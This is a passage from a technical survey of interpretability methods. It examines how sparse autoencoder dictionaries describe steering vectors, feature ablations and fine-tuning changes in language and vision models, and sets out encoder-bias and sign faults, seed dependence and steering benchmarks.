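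The underlying problem is that all activations at a given layer have some components in common, whatever the text. On random text, activations at layer 14 have a large negative component along the direction that latent 4888 reads. During training, the encoder learned a bias of +86.20 to offset it, so the latent's input is usually near zero. (By the encoder's equation, a zero vector should return exactly this bias. The paper doesn't explain why it returned 89.06.)

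The shared component is in both h(x, y₊) and h(x, y₋), so subtraction removes it. The encoder still adds 86.20 to offset the shared component, and multiplying the vector by ten can't bring that component back.

Arditi and Chen's cosine ranking for emergent misalignment avoided this bias because it didn't use the encoder.

### A decrease that looks like an increase

Even without the bias, an SAE could not describe a steering vector correctly, because its latents can't have negative strengths. Nonnegative strengths are reasonable for an activation, where a property is either present to some degree or absent, but a steering vector is a difference between activations, so it can also represent a decrease in a property.

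Of the latents that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative prompts. For each of the seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues took the 100 latents with the largest average differences and found that between 44 and 58 of them fired more strongly on the negative prompts. About half of the changes these vectors make are therefore decreases in latent activations, and encoding the vectors directly tends to show those latents as inactive.

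Latent 14004 fires strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector should lower it. This decrease can also appear as activation of latent 3517, which rarely fires on either set of prompts but has a nearly opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.82).

Let d and e be the unit-length directions of latents 14004 and 3517, and suppose the vector is −d. The correct code is −1 for latent 14004, which the SAE can't produce. But the vector's component along e is −d · e = 0.82, so latent 3517 can fire at 0.82. This reproduces 67% of the vector's squared length (0.82²), a good enough fit to look like a real finding. The researcher would report that the vector adds whatever latent 3517 represents, even though that latent is hardly ever active in the data that produced the vector.

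Cosine rankings have the same weakness if researchers read only the top of the list. For the vector −d, latent 3517 would score 0.82 and appear near the top, while latent 14004 would score −1 and come last.

### Encoding before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two activations in each pair separately and subtracting one code from the other. The encoder then receives ordinary activations with their shared components intact, and the difference between the two non-negative codes can have negative entries.

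A small example shows both faults and the repair. Suppose activations have two entries and all share the component (−10, 0). Latent p reads the direction (1, 0) and has a bias of +10 to offset the shared component. Latent q reads the direction (−0.8, 0.6) and has a bias of −8 for the same reason. The two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.8, and both latents have a threshold of 0. The activation is (−9, 0) on the positive prompt and (−6, 0) on the negative prompt, so the steering vector is (−3, 0).

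| Input or calculation | Latent p | Latent q |
|---|---|---|
| Positive activation, (−9, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Negative activation, (−6, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Positive code minus negative code | −3 | 0 |
| Steering vector encoded directly, (−3, 0) | 7 | 0 |
| Steering vector times five, (−15, 0) | 0 | 4 |

Subtracting the codes gives the correct change in p, a fall of 3. Encoding the steering vector directly makes p look strongly present. Lengthening the vector before encoding it makes p disappear and q appear, although q was inactive on both prompts.

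Most frozen-SAE studies of fine-tuning already use this procedure, but they compare the tuned and original models instead of positive and negative prompts. Both uses have the same drawback, because subtracting the codes leaves out two reconstruction errors, one for each prompt or model.

If the two errors are equally large and unrelated, the squared error of the difference is twice that of a single activation. This error can be large relative to the difference, which is small. For example, if two activations have length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, their difference has a squared length of 2(1 − 0.9) × 100 = 20. If the SAE reconstructs each activation with a squared error of 15, the squared error of the difference is 30, which is larger than the squared length of the difference.

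The error will often be smaller in practice. Two prompts that differ by one letter probably have similar errors, which partly cancel, and averaging over 290 pairs reduces the random variation. Any error the dictionary consistently makes on one kind of prompt will remain in the average.

Mayne and colleagues left it to future work to test whether a vector built this way steers like the original. Conmy and Nanda had already tried something similar with the wedding vector, with mixed results, but they found that latents active only on the negative prompt were important to the vector's effect, which supports the case for negative strengths. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) builds vectors for individual languages by subtracting average codes, and reports that this separates the languages better than subtracting raw activations.

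### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

Another option is to discard the encoder and search the dictionary for a few directions that add up to the vector. In the same DeepMind notes, Lewis Smith describes a method for this called gradient pursuit:

1. Find the dictionary direction with the largest dot product with the part of the vector not yet explained.
2. Add it to the selected set.
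3. Adjust the strengths of all selected directions to reduce the remaining error.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of steps.

This method has no encoder bias, so a vector of zeros gets a code of zeros. But Smith's version sets negative strengths to zero, as an SAE does, and would still represent −d as an increase in latent 3517. That restriction is easy to remove, and the older algorithms behind gradient pursuit allow negative strengths.

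Smith found that gradient pursuit and the encoder often selected different latents for ordinary activations. For one latent he examined, the two methods gave similar strengths when it was strongly active and almost unrelated strengths when it was weakly active. The weaker entries in a list of changes may therefore depend on the encoder even when the dictionary stays the same.

*Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* (2024) tried gradient pursuit on task vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation without any examples. A task vector is an average of activations, with nothing subtracted, so it still contains the shared components. Gradient pursuit first selected latents that fire on most text, sometimes about 30 of them, before any related to the task. The researchers instead started from the encoder's code and adjusted the strengths to improve performance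 on the task, with a penalty for using many latents. This reduced about 100 active latents to between 8 and 15, many of them clearly related to the task. The remaining latents can produce the behaviour, but they may not be the ones the original vector contained. The researchers rate their method's faithfulness to the original vector as low.

Sometimes the choice of method makes no difference. In *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, three methods found the same top two latents for a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model: gradient pursuit, another search algorithm, and encoding before subtracting. Both latents appear to be related to refusal, and one seems to fire more on apologies. This is good evidence that the encoder didn't produce the result, but all three methods used the same dictionary, so the result could still depend on it. The paper also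 reports a failed search for a small set of latents that reproduced the effect of a sycophancy vector in Gemma or Gemma 2.

### Dictionaries with signed strengths

Some SAEs are designed to allow negative strengths. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that an ordinary SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to represent a two-way property. Their SAE keeps the k latents with the largest absolute strengths, so a single latent can be positive on "man" and negative on "woman". On four language models, it usually had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

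A dictionary without opposed pairs such as 14004 and 3517 would be less likely to show a decrease as an increase in something else. (Allowing negative strengths also made codes more consistent between seeds in Nelson and colleagues' tests.) But such a dictionary would not fix the first fault, because Zhu and colleagues' encoder still has a bias. A vector of zeros would activate the k latents with the largest biases, positive or negative, so researchers would still need to encode before subtracting.

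Negative strengths are also hard to label. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained signed SAEs on two language models. These had half as many latents as ordinary SAEs, and the share of variance they explained was within 2.5 percentage points of that of ordinary SAEs. But a blinded audit found that the two sides of a latent were rarely nameable opposites. One latent responded to "Parent Revolution" on one side and to media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. If its strength falls by 2, the text may contain less of the first or more of the second. You can tell which from the codes before and after the change, but not from a steering vector alone.

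### An SAE trained on differences

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a new SAE on differences between activations so that steering vectors would be less unusual inputs. They built vectors contrasting biomedical answers with general ones, and unsafe answers with safe ones. Within each contrast, they paired every positive activation with the most similar negative one and took the difference.

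Their SAE has only 16 latents, with an average of four active at a time, and its decoder has no constant term. Latent strengths still can't be negative, but because the SAE is trained on differences, it can learn a latent that points along −d and represents a decrease. The researchers labelled each latent by steering the model with it and having GPT-5.4 describe how the answers changed. They then used language-model judges to remove latents that were irrelevant, badly described or redundant.

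When they lengthened the mean-difference vectors to match the training data and encoded them, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals. A few directions can therefore account for most of a steering vector. But 9 to 14 of the 16 latents were active, far more than the usual four, so a mean difference was still an unusual input even for this SAE.

The researchers repeated the whole procedure with a second seed. They also replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which the differences are largest overall. The table shows how many directions survived the filtering:

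| Contrast | Model and layer | SAE, first seed | SAE, second seed | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Biomedical | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Biomedical | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Biomedical | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Unsafe | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
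| Unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The broad subjects mostly recurred with the second seed. Both seeds produced directions for cell signalling, disease, treatment and research in the biomedical contrast, and for hacking, explosives and misinformation in the unsafe one. The individual entries were less stable. At layer 15 of Llama, each seed gave six directions for the unsafe contrast, but only the first list included one for calling the request illegal, and only the second included one for violent attacks. Hiramatsu and colleagues compared the labels rather than the directions, so directions with similar labels could still differ.

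The number of directions also depended on the size of the dictionary. For the unsafe contrast at layer 13 of Qwen, 7 directions remained with 16 latents, 8 with 32, 18 with 64 and 33 with 128. The larger dictionaries divided the subjects more finely.

SVD produced different concepts from the same differences. At layer 23 of Llama, the only surviving SVD direction for the unsafe contrast concerned the word "online", while the four from the SAE concerned disruption, emotional manipulation, hacking and explosives.

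The filtering accounts for some of the clear labels. When the researchers replaced the SAE's directions with 16 randomly chosen differences per setting, 13 survived the filtering in total, compared with 36 for the SAE. The SAE clearly helps find directions that can be labelled, but a convincing label on a surviving direction is weaker evidence than it seems. Hiramatsu and colleagues say that their decomposition is not unique, and their results support this. It is fairly safe to conclude that the unsafe vector contains something about hacking, but not that it has seven components.

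### What the dictionary still determines

Encoding before subtracting, or using a search that allows negative strengths, removes both of the faults that Mayne and colleagues found, but the description is still limited to the directions in the same dictionary. The Gemma Scope SAE was trained on the base model, whereas the corrigibility vector came from the instruction-tuned one. If the dictionary represents corrigibility as poorly as the web-trained SAE for Qwen represented refusal, no encoder can add the missing direction. Training the dictionary with a different seed or size would also change which latents are available.

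When directions overlap, even a single dictionary can describe the same vector in more than one way. The directions −d and e are 35 degrees apart, so a vector halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. "Latent 14004 fell" and "latent 3517 rose" would each explain 91% of that vector's squared length, and a search that allows negative strengths would choose between them based on tiny differences. Encoding the activations before subtracting them can help decide between the two descriptions by showing which latent was active on the original prompts.

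That answer applies only to those prompts. Mayne and colleagues question whether a steering vector has any single interpretation, since its effect on the latents depends on the activation it is added to. Adding −d lowers latent 14004 if that latent is already active, but otherwise can't lower it and may activate latent 3517 instead. A description of the vector should therefore name the prompts it applies to. Researchers can check the description on new prompts by encoding each activation with and without the vector and subtracting the codes.

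## Steering and ablation effects compared across dictionaries

Researchers often support a claim about a latent by intervening on it. If adding its direction makes a model misaligned, or erasing it stops refusals, the latent does more than correlate with the behaviour. OpenAI's toxic persona latent and the refusal latent in the chat-trained Qwen dictionary both passed such tests, but each test used directions from only one dictionary. If an equally good dictionary gives a much stronger or weaker effect, causal results also depend on the choice of dictionary.

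### Fifteen dictionaries and one causal test

Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, ran such a comparison on AION-1, an open model trained on more than 200 million objects from five sky surveys. AION-1 can estimate properties of a galaxy, such as its brightness, from an image and a detection map, which marks where the survey's software found objects. The model relies heavily on the map. When Kendiukhov moved the map by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged, the brightness estimate typically fell by 79%.

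In the causal test, Kendiukhov checked whether adding a vector to the activations at one layer could undo this error. Kendiukhov measured recovery, the share of the lost brightness that returned. At 0% recovery, the estimate is the same as with the displaced map, and at 100% it is the same as with the correct map.

The simplest vector was a difference in means, the average activation with correct maps minus the average with displaced ones. It recovered 64.3%, and a random vector of the same length recovered 13.4%. Kendiukhov then built one vector from each of 15 SAEs, using the latents that fired much more with correct maps than with displaced ones, and rescaled every vector to the same length. The SAEs came in three sizes and kept an average of k latents active. For k = 32, Kendiukhov trained three seeds of each size. The table gives the recovery for all 15:

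| Dictionary size | k = 16 | k = 32, three seeds | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 38.7% | 62.8%, 63.9%, 45.5% | 63.0% |
| 8,192 | 37.4% | 31.5%, 26.0%, 34.2% | 53.5% |
| 32,768 | 74.7% | 54.2%, 69.7%, 52.2% | 36.4% |

Every dictionary beat the random vector, but only two beat the difference in means. Vectors built from principal components recovered 68.1 to 73.4%, and only one dictionary recovered more.

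The three smallest dictionaries with k = 32 had identical settings, and each left 4.9% of the variance unexplained. Two of them recovered about 63%, and the other recovered 45.5%. Training was not exactly repeatable on Kendiukhov's hardware, so this 18.4-point gap includes some variation not caused by the seed. This matters little to someone who downloads one of these dictionaries, because both sources of variation are equally arbitrary.

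Reconstruction quality didn't predict which dictionaries would steer well. The dictionary with the lowest error recovered 53.5%, while the one with the highest error recovered the most, 74.7%, although only about a tenth of its latents ever fired. Across all 15 dictionaries, the rank correlation between reconstruction error and recovery was 0.25, so if anything, worse reconstruction went with slightly better steering.

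Kendiukhov concludes that a causal evaluation of a single seed is uninformative about dictionaries in general. But the seed doesn't explain everything in the table, since with k = 32, all three middle-sized dictionaries did worse than every dictionary of the other two sizes.

The comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, because it is by construction the average change the test tries to restore. Kendiukhov chose latents by how much their activity differed, not by their causal effect, and a better selection rule might have helped the dictionaries. The results cover one layer of one model.

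Equally good dictionaries can have different steering effects, as in the earlier example of two seeds that divide a plane differently. If the useful change is (1, 0), adding seed A's matching latent produces exactly that change. Adding one of seed B's two nearest latents, with length 1, gives 0.5 in the useful direction and 0.87 sideways. Adding both produces the useful change with no sideways part. The effect depends on both the dictionary and the number of latents a researcher combines.

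### Ablating a latent and its match

A vector built from many latents doesn't show whether individual latents are interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2, an image model that divides each picture into patches and treats every patch as a token. Li paired latents across seeds by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, then compared what happened when each was removed:

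1. Multiply a latent's direction by its strength on each token, and subtract the result from the activations.
2. Run the remaining layers and record the change in the model's output, δ₁.
3. Do the same with the matching latent from the other dictionary to get δ₂.
4. Compute the output error, summed over many images:

error = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which is the error when δ₂ has the same direction as δ₁ but half its size.

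For each setting, Li trained five dictionaries, sampled 128 latents from each, and compared each latent with its match in each of the other four dictionaries, giving 2,560 pairs. In the table, "similar directions" means a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. SigLIP is another image model. Li used the setting in the second row to develop the test.

| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Pairs that pass | Pairs with similar directions | Similar pairs that pass |
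|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 304 (59%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 (41%) | 1,301 | 1,035 (80%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 1,790 (89%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 1,057 (79%) |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or matched latents to a dictionary whose decoder directions stayed random, so the passes aren't due to chance. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, two in five latents with similar directions had different effects.

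The higher pass rate at layer 11 isn't necessarily due to depth. The layer-6 dictionaries used an average of 552 latents per token, compared with 76 for the smaller dictionaries at layer 11, and had far fewer similar pairs to begin with.

Similar directions can have different effects because an ablation also depends on when and how strongly the latent fires. If we compute the same error at the edited layer instead of the output, it equals

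1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' strengths across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two latents have the same direction and overall strength (c = 1, r = 1) but fire mostly on different parts of the images, with ρ = 0.3. The error is then 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, which is higher than the error of 1 from removing nothing.

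Li showed this by copying each dictionary and swapping the latents' encoders while keeping their decoder directions. Every latent had a perfect match by direction, but none of the 640 pairs in any setting passed.

The formula also shows that a similarity of 0.7, a common threshold for counting a latent as shared between seeds, is too lenient for this purpose. The lowest possible error for a given c and ρ is 1 − (cρ)², so an error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two latents with a direction similarity of 0.7 would exceed that error even if they fired on exactly the same tokens. Counts of shared latents therefore probably overstate how many are interchangeable in an experiment.

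Later layers occasionally affect the error too. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output. This was unusual. In the three settings not used for development, the error at the edited layer correctly predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs.

A latent's role could be divided among several latents in the other dictionary, so Li also tried replacing the match with a fitted combination of all the latents in that dictionary. This raised the number of passes at layer 6 only from 304 to 345. The two dictionaries may still span the same subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues propose, because a fixed combination can have the right directions and still be active on the wrong tokens. But a researcher using a dictionary trained from a different seed often can't repeat an experiment that removes a particular latent. Of the 640 latents sampled at layer 6, only 50 had matches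 that passed in all four other dictionaries.

### Equal strength needs a definition

Steering requires a choice of strength, unlike ablation, which removes whatever is there. Comparing two steering directions therefore requires a definition of "equally strong". Kendiukhov gave all vectors the same length, which is only one possible definition.

Suppose the later layers respond only to the first entry of the activation, and the model changes its answer when that entry rises by more than 0.8. Adding (1, 0) changes the answer, but adding (0.6, 0.8) does not, although both vectors have length 1. Scaling the second vector to (1, 1.33) gives it the same effect on the output as the first, so it changes the answer too. Matching the vectors by length tests what a change of a given size does to the model, while matching them by their effect on the output tests whether changes that disturb the model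 equally also have the same effect on a particular answer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, showed that this choice can change a result even when the dictionary stays the same. Their main task used pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, so that the next word should be "is" in one and "are" in the other. They selected 12 latents in a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. In one sentence of each pair, they replaced the strengths of these latents with their strengths in the other sentence. They counted a transfer if the model then preferred the other sentence's verb.

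They did this with two codes. One came from the dictionary's own encoder. The other used the same active latents but adjusted their strengths to minimise reconstruction error. On 304 new inputs, the encoder's code produced 175 transfers. With the refitted code, the result depended on how the researchers matched the strength of the two interventions:

| What they made equal | Transfers lost | Transfers gained | Average difference in effect |
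|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of the added vectors | 11 | 1 | 0.181 |
| KL divergence from the model's normal output | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |

The last column is in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

Matching the output divergence looks much better, but part of the agreement is built in, because researchers must choose the strength by running the model on the test input, and the output they match includes the probabilities of "is" and "are". When Zhang and colleagues left out those two words, the difference was still small (0.029), but two transfers were lost. No definition was best everywhere, and on 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement.

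Two codes from one dictionary can reconstruct activations equally well and produce interventions of equal length, but lead to different conclusions about what a group of latents does. For Gemma 2 9B, the researchers constructed codes that reconstructed the activations at least as well as the encoder's. The vectors these codes added had the same length as the encoder's at every token but pointed in as different a direction as possible. On the 478 inputs where the researchers could also match the output divergence, the effects at equal length differed by an average of 0.752 logits, and 77 transfer decisions changed. Matching the divergence reduced the average difference to 0.028 logits and the number of changed decisions to 8.

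Agreement with the encoder doesn't show that a code is right. The encoder's code is a quick estimate, and the refitted code reconstructs the activations at least as accurately. If the encoder has learned an exception through absorption, a code that agrees with it will contain the same exception. The 11 lost transfers could mean that refitting damaged the code, or that the encoder's code overstated the group's effect. Zhang and colleagues make the same point and treat the encoder only as a reference.

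### SAE latents against differences in means

Comparisons on language models mostly test whether a latent steers better than a direction computed from labelled examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on sets of 500 concepts for Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The difference in means used 144 examples per concept, half of them containing it. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives a score of zero.

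SAE latents did worse than the difference in means, and both did much worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that detect something in the input from latents that affect the output, and find that few do both. One latent fired strongly on the word "primary", but steering with it had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school". Another promoted words about hair, but the texts it fired on showed no pattern related to hair.

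They therefore gave each latent an output score, which measures whether amplifying the latent makes the words associated with its direction more likely, and removed latents with low scores. The results for the 9B model were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
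| SAE latents, as measured by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, as measured by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The selected latents scored higher than the difference in means at both layers, but the comparison is uneven. At layer 31, most of the improvement was present before selection, so it must come from other differences in how the two groups ran the test. Excluding a latent during selection also seems to exclude its concept from the score, while the difference-in-means score covers all 500 concepts, including the difficult ones.

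Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got similar results by relabelling latents. They matched each latent's activity to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength separately for each latent. For several forums, steering scored about as high as LoRA but below prompting. This shows that some latents steer well, but the researchers again chose concepts that had a good latent, so someone looking for a particular concept may not find a good latent for it.

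The difference in means had a large advantage on a different task, which was to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in 32 languages. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes work by Gurgurov and colleagues in which a difference in means computed from activations scored 84.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, while one computed from SAE codes scored 42.3. The survey cautions against attributing this gap to the dictionary, because the two methods used different layers and the dictionary may not have covered all the languages.

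Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that the better method depended on the task and the model. Xie steered Gemma 2 models towards step-by-step solutions of mathematics problems, using either one latent or a difference in means, and also tried adding a single word after the question. The percentages are correct answers:

| Model and test | SAE latent | Added word | Difference in means | Added word |
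|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 18.9% | 18.4% ("Since") | 13.0% | 16.4% ("If") |
| 9B, GSM8K | 52.2% | 51.6% ("to") | 58.7% | 58.2% ("First") |
| 9B, SVAMP | 70.8% | 68.3% ("to") | 56.0% | 57.4% ("First") |

Adding each word produced a result close to that of the method beside it. The two methods may therefore differ mainly in which opening word they make more likely, and one word can suit a test better than another. On formatting tasks, the difference in means produced valid JSON 97.6% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best latent. For writing in capital letters, a latent did better (81.6% against 65.5%).

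### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Label quality could help researchers choose between dictionaries if latents with clear labels also steered best. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs, using five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three language models. They scored each SAE's labels with the usual automatic test and measured how well its latents steered on AxBench.

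Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). This means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. It was slightly negative among those with around 500 or more active latents, though these negative values could easily be due to chance.

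The researchers then selected the latents that most changed how confident the model was about its next word. This more than doubled the average steering score on every model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. Interpretability was almost uncorrelated with the size of the improvement (correlation −0.069, interval −0.202 to 0.067). The researchers conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively.

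That conclusion is too strong because the second correlation concerns the percentage improvement, not the final score, and an SAE that starts with a low score has more room to improve. Interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection even if they gained no more from it. The 90 SAEs also include only one run for each combination of model, design and sparsity. If steering varied with the seed as much as it did in AION-1, this noise would weaken the measured correlation even if the relationship were real. The first result is more secure, and it means good labels are only a weak guide to which dictionary will steer well.

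### What a successful intervention establishes

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that steering can confirm a latent's "ground truth" label. A label based on the texts where a latent fires may reflect a quirk of those texts, whereas steering is an experiment that changes the model's behaviour. Their argument is a good reply to the worry that a latent merely correlates with a behaviour, particularly when steering with random directions of the same length has no effect.

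A steering test shows what adding a direction does to the model's output, which may not match what the latent normally represents. The latent that best made Gemma write in capitals had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements. Perhaps the label was wrong, or legal text often contains capitals and the latent covers both. Steering confirms that the direction promotes capital letters, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

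As with the toxic persona latent, successful steering also doesn't show that the latent is the unit the model uses. Suppose the later layers respond only to a direction u, and a latent's direction d has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. Adding 2d then increases the component along u by 1, as adding u would. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar result in practice. Latents with directions close to a probe's steered about as well as the latents researchers normally select by their statistical scores, so successful steering doesn't single out one of them.

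Even the best direction may be only part of the mechanism. In AION-1, the change caused by moving the detection map varied between galaxies, and it took 22 dimensions to describe 90% of what the average direction left out. An intervention can also work through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing part of an activation changed a model's behaviour in this way.

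The more relevant experiment for measuring what fine-tuning did is to return a latent to its old strength in the fine-tuned model and check whether the old behaviour comes back. This keeps the intervention within the range the model produces and tests the measured change instead of the direction alone. Repeating the experiment with the matching latent from another seed would show whether the result depends on the dictionary. If the match has no effect, the first intervention may still help control the model, but the researcher shouldn't describe the latent as the feature that fine-tuning changed.
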